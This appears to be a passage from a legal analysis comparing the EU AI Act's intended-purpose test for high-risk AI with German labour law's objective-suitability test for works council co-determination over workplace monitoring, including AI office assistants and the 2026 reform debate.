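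In the third version, the terms forbid using the chatbot for hiring, but an advertisement shows a recruiter sorting job applications with it. This chatbot is clearly high-risk, like the meeting assistant whose demonstration video shows a manager sorting a team. The Commission hardly needs a presumption to classify it this way, because the advertisement is itself evidence of intended purpose under Article 3(12).

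### Whether this is a capability test

According to abeldantas, who opposes their view, the large model providers object that paragraph 12, read literally, would make almost every general-purpose model high-risk, because customers can use such a model for anything and the ability to do a high-risk task would be enough on its own. In reply, abeldantas says this argument misrepresents the paragraph, which applies only to systems that providers present as able to do anything and whose high-risk uses they do not genuinely exclude.

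He is right about the structure of the rule. If the company rewrote all its materials to exclude the listed uses, its chatbot would leave the high-risk category without any change to the software, which could not happen under a capability trigger. The European Commission also rejects a pure capability test elsewhere in the draft. Software for evaluating tenders is not high-risk just because it is "theoretically capable" of evaluating an offer from a self-employed person, as long as its use does not amount to selecting or judging the person instead of the offer.

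The meeting assistant's provider sells it only for writing minutes, but it can rate the speakers at a meeting about as well as a general chatbot could. Despite these broad abilities, paragraph 12 does not apply to it, because its provider never presented it as broadly applicable.

Capability has the secondary role of determining which high-risk uses a broad description includes. A chatbot that handles only text cannot recognise faces in a crowd, so a promise of help with "any task" would presumably not make it a face recognition system. The Court of Justice gave a similar role to capability in its 2026 judgment on hospital wristbands, allowing capability to narrow the category of medical devices but not widen it.

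Still, the industry's complaint is partly right in practice. Providers sell general-purpose chatbots mainly on their breadth, so they will describe them in their materials as suitable for every use unless they take care not to. For a provider that doesn't take that care, paragraph 12 has nearly the same effect as a capability trigger.

The default is also the reverse of the one in medical device law. A chatbot provider that says nothing about hiring falls inside the high-risk rules, whereas a manufacturer that says nothing about medical use normally stays outside the device rules, even if doctors find its equipment useful. The Court of Justice may not accept this reversal, because Article 3(12) refers to the use that the provider's information specifies, and "any task at work" does not specify hiring in particular. But choosing whom to employ is a task at work, and a company that advertises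 help with all such tasks has little ground to object when an authority reads the claim literally. The Commission's reading is defensible, but it is guidance and does not bind the courts.

Authorities also cannot use missing functions as evidence of a general-purpose system's purpose. The European Commission discusses software that transcribes court hearings and separates the speakers' voices. It considers this software outside the list of sensitive uses, partly because the software has no analytical or evaluative functions, but adds that the answer could change if AI also summarised the key arguments for the judge. The lack of these functions supports the provider's stated purpose. A general chatbot has all of them, so an authority that doubts the provider's account can compare it only with the provider's other statements.

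### What an exclusion does

If a provider consistently excludes all listed high-risk uses, the duties move to the customers who adopt the system for those uses. Suppose that the chatbot has 10,000 business customers and that 500 of them use it to rank job applicants. Without an exclusion, the provider must meet the design duties once, for everyone, and the 500 employers are deployers who use the system as intended. With the exclusion, the provider has no high-risk duties, and each of the 500 has changed the system's purpose and so becomes its provider under Article 25. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, describes such a company as inheriting "the whole classification file". In principle, 500 employers would then each have to assess and document a chatbot that none of them built, although the software would rank the same number of applicants either way.

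This arrangement can reasonably be defended. Terms of use are part of a contract, so an exclusion not only describes the product but also binds customers, and the provider can suspend an account that breaks it. The employer knows that it is ranking applicants, while the provider may not. It is therefore fair to place the duties on an employer that ignores a clear warning. Bertuzzi (2025), in *How AI's 'intended purpose' could define companies' EU regulatory burden*, sees a significant risk here for companies that do not track how their staff use AI.

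The defence is convincing for a large employer with a legal department, but less so for a twelve-person firm whose office manager pasted in some CVs and never read the terms. Applicants gain little from the contract, because they are not parties to it and will rarely learn that the employer broke it. The provider could enforce it, but would have to inspect customers' confidential conversations and cancel the accounts of paying customers.

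An exclusion would protect applicants better if the provider built it into the software. abeldantas argues that providers can do this, since they already train chatbots to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions. He overstates how well those refusals work, because users have repeatedly found ways around them. Hiring uses are also harder to block, since a recruiter and an applicant may send the chatbot the same CV and advertisement. But a provider could block the ranking of large batches of CVs, which few applicants would request, much as Microsoft blocked Copilot from judging the participants in a meeting. Paragraph 12 does not clearly require such technical blocks. The European Commission asks providers to describe the limits on use clearly and coherently, which they can do without changing the software.

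Providers therefore have a strong incentive to exclude high-risk uses in writing, since a few careful paragraphs can replace a risk management system and a conformity assessment. Bertuzzi reported in January 2025 that certain providers of general-purpose systems were already trying to reduce their regulatory exposure by excluding high-risk uses in their acceptable use policies. The Commission published paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines sixteen months later, so the Act's definition of intended purpose was enough to create the incentive.

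Sales departments have an incentive to promote the same uses that a provider might exclude to avoid the Act's duties. According to DLA Piper, many providers of general-purpose AI explicitly advertise uses in human resources, recruitment, legal research and public-sector decisions, all of which touch on the Act's sensitive areas. Under paragraph 12, these providers would have to choose between advertising such uses and relying on the exclusion. Those that chose the exclusion would risk losing sales. The risk would be greater for a start-up that depends on recruiters for its income than for a company with a famous chatbot that employers already know can read CVs.

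A larger provider could also sell two editions, one for recruitment that meets the high-risk requirements and a general one that excludes the listed uses. The general edition would probably be cheaper, so an employer could save money by using it to rank applicants, but would risk being treated as its provider. The larger provider could not avoid the requirements by dividing hiring among several small tools, because the European Commission assesses linked components, including AI agents, by their combined purpose.

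## Objective suitability for monitoring in German labour law

In German labour law, an employer needs the works council's agreement, or failing that a conciliation board's ruling, to introduce equipment for monitoring staff. Under the objective suitability test of the Federal Labour Court (Bundesarbeitsgericht), this right of co-determination covers any equipment that is able to monitor. The provider's description of a product therefore matters very little, whereas a provider can keep a chatbot outside the EU's high-risk rules by describing it carefully. The meeting assistant stores who said what, so it would probably meet the German test as soon as it was introduced.

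The right comes from section 87(1) no. 6 of the Works Constitution Act of 1972. It covers the introduction and use of technical devices "dazu bestimmt" (meant) to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. It exists only where staff have elected a works council, and only as far as no statute or collective agreement already settles the matter.

### Two readings of "dazu bestimmt"

The phrase looks like an intended-use trigger. Malorny, Rech and Daum (2025), in *Digitale Klausurenwerkstatt Arbeitsrecht*, a collection of model exam answers, test it on an invented engineering company that buys Microsoft 365 for its three sites. The programs record data such as the time of day someone worked on a document. The company can look up these data by employee, but it has no interest in doing so and only wants up-to-date software. If "meant" refers to the employer's aim, the works council has no say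 over Word and Outlook, but if it refers to what the device can do, the council has a say because the software lets the company check on individuals.

The case for the first reading is based on the wording and on the legislature's explanation, which referred to devices that "have the purpose" of monitoring. The person who introduces a device normally decides its purpose.

The Federal Labour Court nevertheless adopted the second reading in a decision of 9 September 1975 (1 ABR 20/74). Malorny and colleagues draw two arguments from it. First, the rule protects employees' personality rights, which include their freedom to develop as individuals and to keep a private sphere. An employer already intrudes on these rights by collecting data about their behaviour, whether or not anybody analyses it. Second, the statute doesn't specify whose view determines what a device is meant for. An outside observer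 might consider a device meant for monitoring even though the employer uses it for something else.

Malorny and colleagues also give two practical reasons. Under the first reading, an employer could avoid co-determination by denying that it planned to monitor. It could also change its mind once the equipment was running. A court would then have to treat that change as a second introduction of the same equipment, and the works council would have to keep checking whether the employer had changed its mind. The same difficulty arises under the AI Act when a deployer changes a system's purpose.

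On 14 September 1984 the court went further (1 ABR 23/82). Service technicians had filled in reports on their work by hand, and a computer evaluated the reports. The court held that a device can monitor by evaluating data, even if people collect the data themselves. In a paper published by the Bundestag, the federal government called this decision trend-setting for personnel information systems. It said the court had drawn important conclusions from the census judgment that the Constitutional Court had issued nine months earlier. That judgment concerned informational self-determination, a person's right to decide how others use their data.

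Employers' lawyers have objected ever since. BVAU's *Schriftliche Stellungnahme* (2021), a statement to a Bundestag committee by an association of in-house employment lawyers, described the court's approach since the 1984 decision as "contra legem" (contrary to the statute). It wanted the legislature to make clear that mere suitability for monitoring is not enough. The court had already taken this approach in 1975, and the association's point about the wording applies equally to that decision.

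The objection has some force. The argument about an outside observer shows only that the employer's private intentions need not be decisive. Such an observer would say that a spreadsheet program is meant for calculation, not for checking attendance. A court that adopted this observer's view would look for a device's typical purpose, which is much narrower than everything the device can do. The aim of protecting personality rights therefore has to justify the step from typical purpose to mere suitability.

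In *1 ABR 43/12* (2013), a case about Google Maps, the Bundesarbeitsgericht explained how monitoring by a device differs from monitoring by a human supervisor. A device can process data without a break and reach parts of a person's life that a human observer could not. Employees often can't perceive the monitoring and usually can't avoid it, so it can make them more dependent on the employer. These effects follow from how the device works, which is a good reason to consider the device before the employer's plans. It is a weaker reason to ignore those plans altogether, because an employer that never looks at the data does less harm than one that looks every day.

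Köllmann (2021) agrees with the court in *Implementierung elektronischer Überwachungseinrichtungen durch Betriebsvereinbarungen vor dem Hintergrund der DSGVO*, a doctoral thesis on workplace monitoring and data protection.

### The headset decision

The Bundesarbeitsgericht applied the test to headsets in *Technische Überwachungseinrichtung* (2024), its decision of 16 July (1 ABR 16/23). A clothing chain with its parent company in Dublin wanted staff in its German shops to talk to each other over headsets. One branch, with more than 200 employees and a works council of nine, was to get about 34 headsets. Managers and supervisors had to wear one, as did one person each at the tills, in the fitting rooms and in the team that tidied up and handled returns. Wearing one was voluntary for everyone else.

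All the headsets in a branch formed a single group, so everyone wearing one heard whatever anyone said. The system could not record speech, but it sent an internet portal each headset's name, its registration data and the times when it connected to the base station. Only the corporate group's IT staff in Dublin operated the portal. Employees took any headset from the charging station in the morning and put it back after work, and nobody noted who had used which.

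The works council asked the courts to forbid the headsets until it had agreed to them or a conciliation board had ruled. It lost in two lower courts and then in the Federal Labour Court, which nevertheless accepted its main argument that the headsets were subject to co-determination.

Paragraph 25 of the decision sets out the test. Monitoring is a process that collects information about employees' behaviour or performance and, as a rule, records it for later use. The device itself must collect, store or process data automatically, but it need only perform part of the monitoring process. A device is "meant" for monitoring if it is objectively suitable for collecting or recording such information, regardless of whether the employer intends to monitor.

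Under this test, the portal alone would not have triggered co-determination. It processed data automatically, but the data concerned headsets, and nobody could link a headset to a person. The court considered it merely theoretical that a supervisor might watch an employee pick up a headset and find out its identification data. For the same reason, the judges did not need to determine whether the portal could label headsets with employees' names.

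That last point limits what "able to monitor" means. The court considered the system with its given functions, as the chain had organised its use, not what the software could do in a shop that used it differently. If the branch began to issue personal headsets, the connection times would show when each employee was online, and the portal data would probably be enough for the system to count as able to monitor employees, without any change to the software.

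Managers could, however, monitor the live conversations. A manager wearing a headset could, as the chain itself had stressed, listen at any time to everyone else wearing one. This would have been impossible across a whole shop without the system. Employees could not avoid it by taking the headset off or turning the volume down to zero, because a manager might infer from their silence that they were not working properly. Managers could also identify speakers by their voice, the topic or the duty roster, and colleagues might address each other by name.

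The chain argued that nothing was recorded. The Bundesarbeitsgericht held that this made no difference, because the system collected and transmitted the speech by technical means and made it audible to a supervisor. The court's 2013 decision on Google Maps had seemed stricter, because it required information to remain available for at least a certain time. The 2024 test uses the phrase "collect and/or record" where the earlier one used "collect and record". The court had already treated cameras that stored no pictures as monitoring devices in a 2016 case about a hospital, so the change is less abrupt than it looks.

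The local works council still lost because the right belonged to the company-wide works council. In a company with several works councils, the company-wide council deals with matters that affect more than one site and objectively require a uniform rule. An employer's wish for uniformity or lower costs does not create such a need. The judges found a need here because IT staff in Dublin ran the system for all branches through the portal, and the local branch had no IT department of its own.

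Which council held the right therefore depended on the portal, although the portal's data could not have triggered the right. The judges treated the headsets, software and portal as a single device and refused to divide responsibility for it between two councils. The case confirmed a broad trigger but did not stop the headsets in any shop, because the chain had agreed on their use with its company-wide council in 2021.

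### The device's own part in the monitoring

The main limit on the German test is that the device must do at least part of the monitoring. In the Google Maps case, for example, an employee of a logistics company in the Deutsche Post DHL group claimed travel expenses for attending a staff meeting in June 2009. The branch manager thought the distance was too long, entered the employee's home address and the place of the meeting into Google Maps, and found a shorter route. The employee later received a formal warning. The works council demanded that the company stop using the route planner in this way until the two sides reached an agreement.

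The Bundesarbeitsgericht rejected the demand. Google Maps proposes routes between two places but, unlike a satellite tracker in the car, it does not record the route actually driven. A person also started the check. The clerk handling the expenses decided whether to use the route planner and what to do about a discrepancy, and no particular consequence followed automatically.

The first reason is the better one. A manager with a headset also decides when to listen and how to react, yet the rule covered the headsets. The cases differ because the headsets picked up what employees were doing and passed it on, while Google Maps produced only a distance that would have been the same for any driver. If a human decision to start the check were enough to avoid co-determination, an employer could install almost any searchable record of its staff, as long as a manager had to start each search.

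One passage of the Google Maps decision fits the objective test poorly. The lower courts had not established whether the company used the route planner to test employees' honesty or only to work out the shortest route, which was all it paid for. If the company only worked out the route, the judges wrote, the device would not even have been "meant" for monitoring. This sounds as if the employer's use mattered. A more modest explanation is that a company that pays for the shortest route doesn't need the employee's own figure to calculate it, so the check would reveal nothing about the employee's conduct. Köllmann denies that the decision marked a change of approach, and the headset decision supports him, since it cites the Google Maps case for the rule that intention is irrelevant.

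Even trivial or everyday software can meet the requirement, because section 87(1) no. 6 has no minimum threshold. In 2018 the court dealt with an employer that recorded staff attendance in Excel, where someone has to type in the data (1 ABN 36/18). The court refused the employer permission for a further appeal because its earlier case law already answered the question.

The same attendance list on paper would not have needed the works council's agreement, at least under this rule, because paper is not a technical device. This distinction seems odd if the rule exists to stop serious surveillance, but it is easier to defend as a consequence of the 1984 decision, since a spreadsheet can sort, add up and compare a year of attendance in seconds, whoever typed the entries. Still, the critics' complaint about the wording is most persuasive in the Excel case, because hardly anybody would describe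 a spreadsheet program as meant for monitoring.

### Identifiable people and realistic possibilities

The data must normally also relate to identifiable employees. Figures for a group are enough only if pressure on the group also affects its individual members. The Federal Labour Court accepted this in 1994 for groups of six to eight people on group piecework, where pay depends on joint output and members know who is working slowly. In the headset case, the court found neither a comparably small group nor a comparable bond between its members, so the anonymous portal data put no such pressure on individuals.

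Malorny and colleagues apply the same idea to Workplace Analytics, a machine-learning program in their hypothetical company's software package that reports how long teams take over their tasks. The reports name no individuals, but each team has only five members and its own projects. In their view, the pressure of being monitored therefore reaches each member. So an employer cannot avoid co-determination by anonymising reports if the groups are small.

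Information about identifiable employees can also come from members of the public. In its Facebook decision of 13 December 2016 (1 ABR 7/15), the court considered a blood donation service's page, where visitors could post public comments. Some complained about how staff had treated them. The staff wore name badges at donation sessions, so a comment could easily be traced to a particular employee. The court held that the service needed the works council's agreement to let visitors publish comments directly on the page, but not to run the page itself.

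In the Facebook case, a donor observes the employee and writes the criticism, while Facebook stores it and makes it visible to the public, including the employer. On the court's approach, this technical part is enough to make Facebook objectively suitable for monitoring. The Google Maps case came out differently, although a person did much of the work there too, because the route planner never held any information about an employee's conduct. Köllmann considers the criticism of the Facebook decision unjustified.

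The Federal Administrative Court, which hears such disputes for federal public bodies, was more cautious in May 2023 (5 P 16.21). The case concerned the German pension insurance fund's pages on Facebook, Instagram and Twitter, where users could comment on its posts. The law on staff councils, the public sector's counterpart to works councils, uses the same phrase about devices meant for monitoring. The court accepted that storing comments about employees and making them available could amount to monitoring. But because it is uncertain in advance whether such comments will appear, the court required a sufficient probability that they would, judged objectively and in light of the individual case.

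How a public body designs its pages affects that probability. Users are more likely to comment on employees under posts that show named employees at work than under general information about pensions. The comments users have already left also count. A private-sector works council could therefore have a right over a comment function even though a staff council would have no such right over a similar one.

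The administrative judges in effect added a foreseeable-use test to a capability trigger. This makes the trigger more precise but harder to apply. A staff council can check in a minute whether a page allows comments, but it may need months of observation to show that people are likely to comment on staff.

The labour judges sometimes make such predictions too. In the headset case, they counted the possibility that a manager would recognise a voice but disregarded the far less likely possibility that one would learn a headset's identification data. The two courts are therefore closer than their formulas suggest. The labour court considers likelihood mainly when it asks whether someone could link the data to a person, while the administrative court also considers how likely the data are to exist at all.

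### Monitoring pressure as a harm

In the headset decision, the court was mainly concerned with the "constant monitoring pressure" on employees who know that a manager may be listening. People who could be observed at any moment behave more cautiously, and the court treats this loss of freedom as an injury to their personality rights, even before any manager listens.

The same harm was more severe in an earlier case, the Bundesarbeitsgericht's *Technische Überwachungseinrichtung* (2017), which concerned an insurance company with 38 claims offices. The company's software was to count each claims handler's processed cases, answered calls, call lengths and backlog, among other things. Every week it would compare the results with the average of the handler's group, over periods of one, four and 26 weeks. For many of the figures, a deviation of 10% or 20% was brought to the group leader's attention,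 and the leader had to discuss any lasting deviation on a main figure with the handler.

The court was not persuaded by the company's point that only a few people could see the individual reports, and only for limited periods. Handlers had to assume throughout their working day that the system was measuring nearly everything they did, and they would feel a constant need to avoid standing out. They could not tell how they were doing, because the benchmark was the group's average, which they learned only afterwards. If a few quick colleagues joined the group, a handler could stand out without working any differently. The figures also did not reflect how difficult the cases were or how well the handler had dealt with them.

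The insurer intended to evaluate its staff every week, while the clothing chain's managers may have listened only for requests to open another till. Pressure on employees is plausible in both cases, but surely stronger at the insurer. In the headset case, the court infers the pressure from how the system works, without evidence from the employees about how they felt. That inference is a reasonable basis for a right to negotiate, but would be a weak basis for a ban.

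Employees also have to know that a device can monitor them before they feel pressure from it. The judges are equally concerned about monitoring that employees cannot perceive, but this is a separate harm because it intrudes on people who have no chance to adjust or object. Co-determination addresses hidden monitoring well, because the employer has to explain to the works council what the equipment can do. Explaining it to the staff might increase the pressure, unless the agreement also limits who may use the monitoring function and for what purpose.

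### Negotiation, conciliation and injunctions

A device's objective suitability for monitoring triggers an early duty to negotiate with the works council. According to Malorny and colleagues, an employer "introduces" a device once it has firmly decided to acquire the device, and "uses" it once the device is in operation and begins to process data about behaviour. An employer should therefore approach the works council before placing the order.

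In the Bundesarbeitsgericht's *Konzernbetriebsrat* (2016), a hospital had two cameras at a ward for newborn babies and twenty more outdoors at barriers, entrances and helicopter pads. The ward cameras showed pictures on monitors without storing them. Nobody disputed that co-determination applied. The court listed matters for the hospital and its works council to settle, including the hardware, what the cameras would film and for how long, and how the hospital would use and archive the pictures.

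As in the headset case, the court had to decide who had to negotiate, but it reached the opposite result. The works council for the whole hospital group wanted to negotiate, but the court found this unnecessary because no other company in the group had access to the cameras or received their data. Employees of other companies who worked at the hospital also appeared on camera. Their own employers and works councils had to agree whether, and on what terms, they would work within the cameras' view.

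If the talks fail, either the employer or the works council can turn to a conciliation board, which has equal numbers of members from each side and a neutral chair. The board's ruling takes the place of an agreement. The works council can therefore delay a system and influence its terms, but an employer with a good case can obtain a ruling that allows the system over the council's objections.

Such a ruling can permit extensive monitoring. In a 1986 case about logging staff telephone calls, reported by the legal publisher Haufe, the court even let the employer log the time and duration of the works council's long-distance calls. It did not consider this an unlawful obstruction of the council's work.

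There is a limit to how much monitoring is allowed, however, and the insurance company's statistics system exceeded it. A conciliation board had approved the system in June 2012. The company-wide works council challenged the board's ruling and lost twice before the Bundesarbeitsgericht declared it void in April 2017. The court held that the intrusion on personality rights was out of proportion to the company's legitimate interest in distributing work fairly. As a milder alternative, the judges mentioned collecting specific data for a limited time, for instance in offices whose productivity had differed noticeably from the average. The works council's agreement would presumably not have made the system lawful either, since employer and works council must both respect personality rights.

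An employer that goes ahead without an agreement or a ruling risks an injunction. The Works Constitution Act expressly provides for one only in cases of gross violation, and taking a defensible position on an unsettled legal question is not a gross violation. In 1983 the Federal Labour Court refused to go beyond this, but it later recognised a general claim to an injunction when an employer disregards co-determination rights under section 87. The reasoning, as Malorny and colleagues explain it, is that the Act obliges both sides to work together in good faith, and that the works council's strongest rights would be worth little if it could not enforce them in advance. Once an employer has violated these rights, the courts presume that it may do so again.

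The injunction lasts only until the two sides agree or the board rules. In the Google Maps case, the works council also asked for a fine of up to €10,000 for each breach, but winning would have given it only a say in the decision. The rule therefore has a very broad trigger, but the duty it imposes leaves the final decision open.

Even so, the duty takes time to fulfil. BVAU complained that companies face a flood of new programs and updates, and that negotiating over them takes immense effort. Often, it said, the resulting agreement merely records that the employer will not evaluate any data on behaviour or performance. BVAU sees this as proof that the negotiations were unnecessary, since the employer never wanted the data. But the agreement gives employees a binding promise that the works council can enforce in court, where previously they had only the employer's word.

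## German co-determination applied to AI, and the dispute over reform

The first German court to rule on ChatGPT at work decided against the works council, even though the objective test is broad. The Hamburg Labour Court decided the case (24 BVGa 1/24) on 16 January 2024, and Schulke and Papke describe it in *Germany*, an article for the employment law firm Littler. An employer wanted to let its staff use generative AI and published guidelines on its intranet, but it bought no licences. Staff who wanted to use ChatGPT had to open a private account at their own expense and reach it through a web browser. According to Loschelder's *ArbG Hamburg* (2024), a law firm's newsletter, nobody was obliged to use AI.

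The group works council, which represents employees across a group of companies, applied for an interim injunction to make the employer block ChatGPT and lost on every point. Works councils have a say in rules about conduct in the workplace, but the court read the guidelines as instructions on how to do the work, which an employer may give without the council's agreement. The judges also saw no concrete risk that would have given the council a say on health protection grounds.

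The court found that the employer could not monitor private accounts and was not told who used ChatGPT, when, for how long or for what. The browser recorded visits, but according to the law firm SKW Schwarz, the court attributed this to how browsers work, not to any special feature of ChatGPT. The employer and the group works council already had an agreement on browsers.

The provider of a private chatbot account may hold a full history of an employee's questions, but this did not matter in the Hamburg case because the employer could not see it. A system therefore counts as "able to monitor" only if it lets the employer monitor, and the same chatbot can meet or fail this test depending on who holds the account. In the headset decision six months later, the Federal Labour Court also considered the equipment as the employer had set it up, so the Hamburg result would probably still stand.

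The ruling gives employers an incentive to have staff use private accounts. This avoids negotiation with the works council, but it leaves the employer with less control over what happens to confidential data. Loschelder advises employers to make staff aware of the risks to data protection, trade secrets and copyright, but this protects employers less well than a contract with the provider would. The works council keeps only its rights to information and consultation under section 90 of the Works Constitution Act, which expressly mentions AI. The court held that a breach of those rights would not justify an injunction.

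This was a first-instance decision in interim proceedings, and Schulke and Papke leave open whether other courts will follow it. CMS notes that the highest labour court has yet to rule on many questions about AI and co-determination.

### Company accounts and updates

Schulke and Papke, who welcome the decision as a relief for companies, expect a different assessment when the employer provides the accounts. Loschelder explains that providers often let a business customer analyse how its employees use the AI, and that Microsoft builds Copilot into Office 365, which gives the employer further ways to check on them. Universities face the same distinction. Zöllner (2024), in *Künstliche Intelligenz und Mitbestimmung im Hochschul- und Wissenschaftsbetrieb*, compares the Hamburg case with UHHGPT, an AI system that a university runs for its own staff.

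Most company AI meets the objective test because staff have to log in, which lets the provider bill the company and keep strangers out. The service can then link each request to a person and a time, and it often stores the text as well. Even if nobody designed the log for supervision, a manager can use it to see that an employee asked for help with the same spreadsheet formula nine times in a week. Before generative AI, a manager would have needed hours to read through such a log, but a language model can summarise it in a minute.

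*KI in der Arbeitswelt* (2025), a position paper by the textile employers' association Südwesttextil, concludes that the co-determination right covers every AI system that makes monitoring even theoretically possible. This slightly overstates the right's scope, since the Federal Labour Court disregarded a merely theoretical link between headsets and their wearers. The right would not cover a camera that sorts faulty bolts on a conveyor belt and records nothing about the workers. For AI office assistants, though, the association's description is roughly accurate.

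Covington, in *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026), advises companies to assess early whether they must involve the works council. That assessment can go out of date because providers keep changing cloud software after customers buy it. In November 2026 the Austrian trade union federation ÖGB (2026) objected to Smart Reports, a new feature from the AI company Anthropic. Companies can use the feature to analyse how their employees use AI and to see which uses it classes as inefficient or private. Some settings allow companies to attribute the results to individuals.

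Sebastian Klocker, ÖGB's digitalisation expert, was not reassured by companies' insistence that they do not intend such systems to monitor individuals. An intended-use trigger would give that assurance considerable weight, but German courts would ignore it and look at what the reports can show. A works council that had agreed to the assistant in spring would have good grounds to reopen talks in autumn, even though its employer had bought nothing new.

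The outcome is less clear if the employer leaves the individual reports switched off. The headset decision supports judging the system as the employer has set it up. But everyone in the shop would have seen personal headsets being handed out, while an administrator can switch on individual reports in seconds without anyone noticing. A court could therefore reasonably treat the available setting as part of what the system can do.

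If a security patch leaves logs and reports unchanged, the employer and works council have nothing new to settle about monitoring. But someone still has to confirm that the update is only a patch, and for a company with dozens of cloud services, these checks are a large part of the work.

### The employers' case for narrowing the test

Employers complain partly about the time co-determination takes. The in-house lawyers' association BVAU complained of a flood of software in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the volume has grown since. If a company must reach an agreement before it introduces a tool, the provider may have replaced the tool by the time both sides sign. The employer also pays for meetings, lawyers and conciliation.

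The reformers' better argument is that the trigger no longer singles out systems that put employees at risk. If nearly every program meets the test, the works council has to find the dangerous ones itself. This should worry employees too, because the council's time is limited, and reviewing a translation tool leaves less of it for software that ranks staff.

A reform could narrow the trigger, as BVAU wants, to cases where the employer actually uses the system to monitor behaviour or performance. The Hamburg guidelines would still fall outside it, as would most chatbots with company accounts, as long as nobody evaluated the logs.

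An actual-use trigger can take effect too late, because the logs begin on the first day. Suppose a company introduces an AI assistant in January and decides in September to find out who has been using it for private questions. The works council would gain its co-determination right only in September, when the employer already holds eight months of records about people who had no reason to be careful. Under the present test, the two sides can settle in January how long to keep the logs and who may open them. Deleting the old records in September would partly fix the problem, but only if the works council learned of the employer's plan before anyone had looked at them.

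"Actual use for monitoring" also leaves some cases unclear. A finance department might study usage logs only to cancel unneeded licences, but it would also learn which employees rarely use the assistant. A security team might read the same logs to trace a leak. In both cases the employer could sincerely deny that it was checking anyone's performance, and courts would have to decide which purposes count as monitoring.

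### The unions' case and framework agreements

German unions do not oppose AI as such. The metalworkers' union IG Metall writes in its guide for works councils, *Künstliche Intelligenz*, that AI is necessary to strengthen Germany as a place to do business and can help create skilled jobs. It wants works councils to shape how companies use it. In *KI in der Arbeitswelt* (2026), the union federation DGB goes further and calls for new, clear rules on co-determination. It also concedes that reliable studies of AI's effects on employees and the quality of work are rare, so both sides are arguing largely from experience and principle.

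Ernesto Klengel, a labour-law scholar who directs an institute at the union-linked Hans Böckler Foundation, agrees with the employers that company-by-company bargaining has limits, but he draws the opposite conclusion. Klengel (2026), *Heute diskutieren über die Lösungen von morgen*, argues that works councils do their best to reduce the risks of AI, and that standards above the company level will be indispensable in the medium term. Such standards could spare thousands of works councils from each negotiating the same safeguard for the same Microsoft product. However, they would add to works councils' rights and would not justify narrowing the trigger.

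Employers and works councils can already handle large numbers of AI systems through a framework agreement, a works agreement that sets general rules for AI and a procedure for each new system. It might forbid the use of chatbot logs in appraisals, let only two named administrators see them, and allow the employer to introduce a harmless update after a short notice period. A system that scores or ranks people would still need separate negotiations.

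Suppose that 200 new tools and updates meet the objective test in one company each year, and that separate talks on each would take five hours, or 1,000 hours in all. If a framework agreement requires only a notice for 180 of them, and each notice takes 15 minutes to check, the notices take 45 hours and talks on the other 20 take 100. The total falls to 145 hours without any change to the trigger. The saving depends on how many cases are routine and whether the employer sorts them honestly.

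German courts let a works council agree to rules in advance but not surrender the whole decision to the employer, so the agreement has to say what counts as routine. Bitkom's *Künstliche Intelligenz und Mitbestimmung* (2026), a guide by the digital industry's association, sets out the main elements of an AI agreement and discusses when one is the right approach. HUMAINE, a publicly funded research centre, has published *Kommentierte Muster-Betriebsvereinbarung KI* (2026), an annotated model text for people drafting their own agreement, with an example from Deutsche Telekom. A company that negotiates well can therefore reduce the burden without waiting for the Bundestag to act. This probably won't work if the works council distrusts the company, because a notice procedure depends on the council believing the notices it receives.

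### What managers and works councils report

The best evidence on practice comes from two telephone surveys for the Weizenbaum Institute, a publicly funded research institute in Berlin. *Zunehmender KI-Einsatz in der Arbeitswelt* (Krzywdzinski and Wotschack 2026) compares 385 establishments surveyed in 2024 with 440 surveyed in 2025. Interviewers spoke to a manager in every establishment and also to a works council member in 224 of them in 2024 and 233 in 2025. They asked which AI applications were in use, the aims and difficulties of introducing them, how they affected work, and what role the works council played.

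The sample is skewed towards establishments likely to use AI. All had a works council and at least 50 employees, and about half had 250 or more. They came from manufacturing, energy and selected services such as trade, logistics and finance. The researchers interviewed 160 establishments in both years, which helps to separate real changes from differences between the samples.

| Reported by managers or works councils | 2024 | 2025 |
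|---|---|---|
| At least one AI application in regular operation (managers) | 50% | 62% |
| Works agreement specifically on AI | 2% | 13% |
| Works agreement on IT systems that also covers AI | 25% | 37% |
| Works council gets enough information from management to understand the AI in use | 25% | 37% |
| Works council has enough advice from outside experts | 47% | 33% |
| Works council and management dispute what counts as AI | 22% | 28% |

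The number of establishments with an agreement specifically on AI rose from 4 to 31. Among those interviewed twice, it rose from 2 to 12, so a change of sample does not explain the increase. Seven in eight works councils still had no such agreement in 2025, though some could rely on a general IT agreement.

The objective test does not use the term "AI", and spreadsheets and chatbots both meet it. Krzywdzinski and Wotschack suggest that the dispute over what counts as AI may be about money rather than the trigger, because a 2021 reform lets works councils call in an outside expert on AI at the employer's expense. In 2025, 17% had done so.

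Management involved works councils much less consistently than their broad right would suggest. In 2025, 53% of works councils reported that management regularly or always involved them in introducing new technology, 44% in overseeing its use and 35% in planning. The researchers describe two worlds of co-determination, one cooperative and one in which works councils must keep fighting for rights the law already gives them. In the second, the two sides clash over issues such as the length of trials, outside experts, performance monitoring and data handling. Gerst, who works on policy at IG Metall, reports a similar result from the union's 2025 survey, in which 45% of works councils had no part in projects to transform their companies.

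These figures suggest that a broad trigger guarantees less in practice than its wording implies. They don't prove that half of employers break the law, since the questions covered new technology in general and an older agreement may already have settled some cases. The selection problem is also more pressing because only 39% of works councils in establishments with AI thought they had enough time to get to know the technology.

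The surveys do little to support the employers' case either. AI spread quickly in establishments that all had works councils, so co-determination does not stop adoption, but it might slow it. Krzywdzinski and Wotschack did not measure how long negotiations took, and they had no comparison group of establishments without works councils. Their list of ten difficulties covered areas such as data protection, staff and finance but not co-determination, so managers could not select it. The most common difficulty in 2025, named by about three-fifths, was protecting against data protection risks.

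The researchers also report that employees accept AI more readily where management involves the works council. That fits the unions' view that early talks prevent problems later, but well-run companies may equally be more likely both to talk to their works councils and to introduce better software. To settle the question of delay, a study would need to record when each company first proposed a system, when talks began and ended, and when staff started using it. It would also have to allow for the weeks the company spent waiting for its own data protection officer or the provider.

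### The reform talks of 2026

The governing coalition of CDU/CSU and SPD took up the employers' complaint in a programme of 34 measures on 2 July 2026. In point 20 of the Bundesregierung's *Ein Programm für Aufschwung und Beschäftigung*, the coalition promises to make it simpler and quicker for companies to introduce software, software updates and updates to technical equipment. It wants to help companies adopt AI and to secure jobs during the digital transformation. It asked employers and unions to work out proposals by mid-October, including possible changes to the law on works councils.

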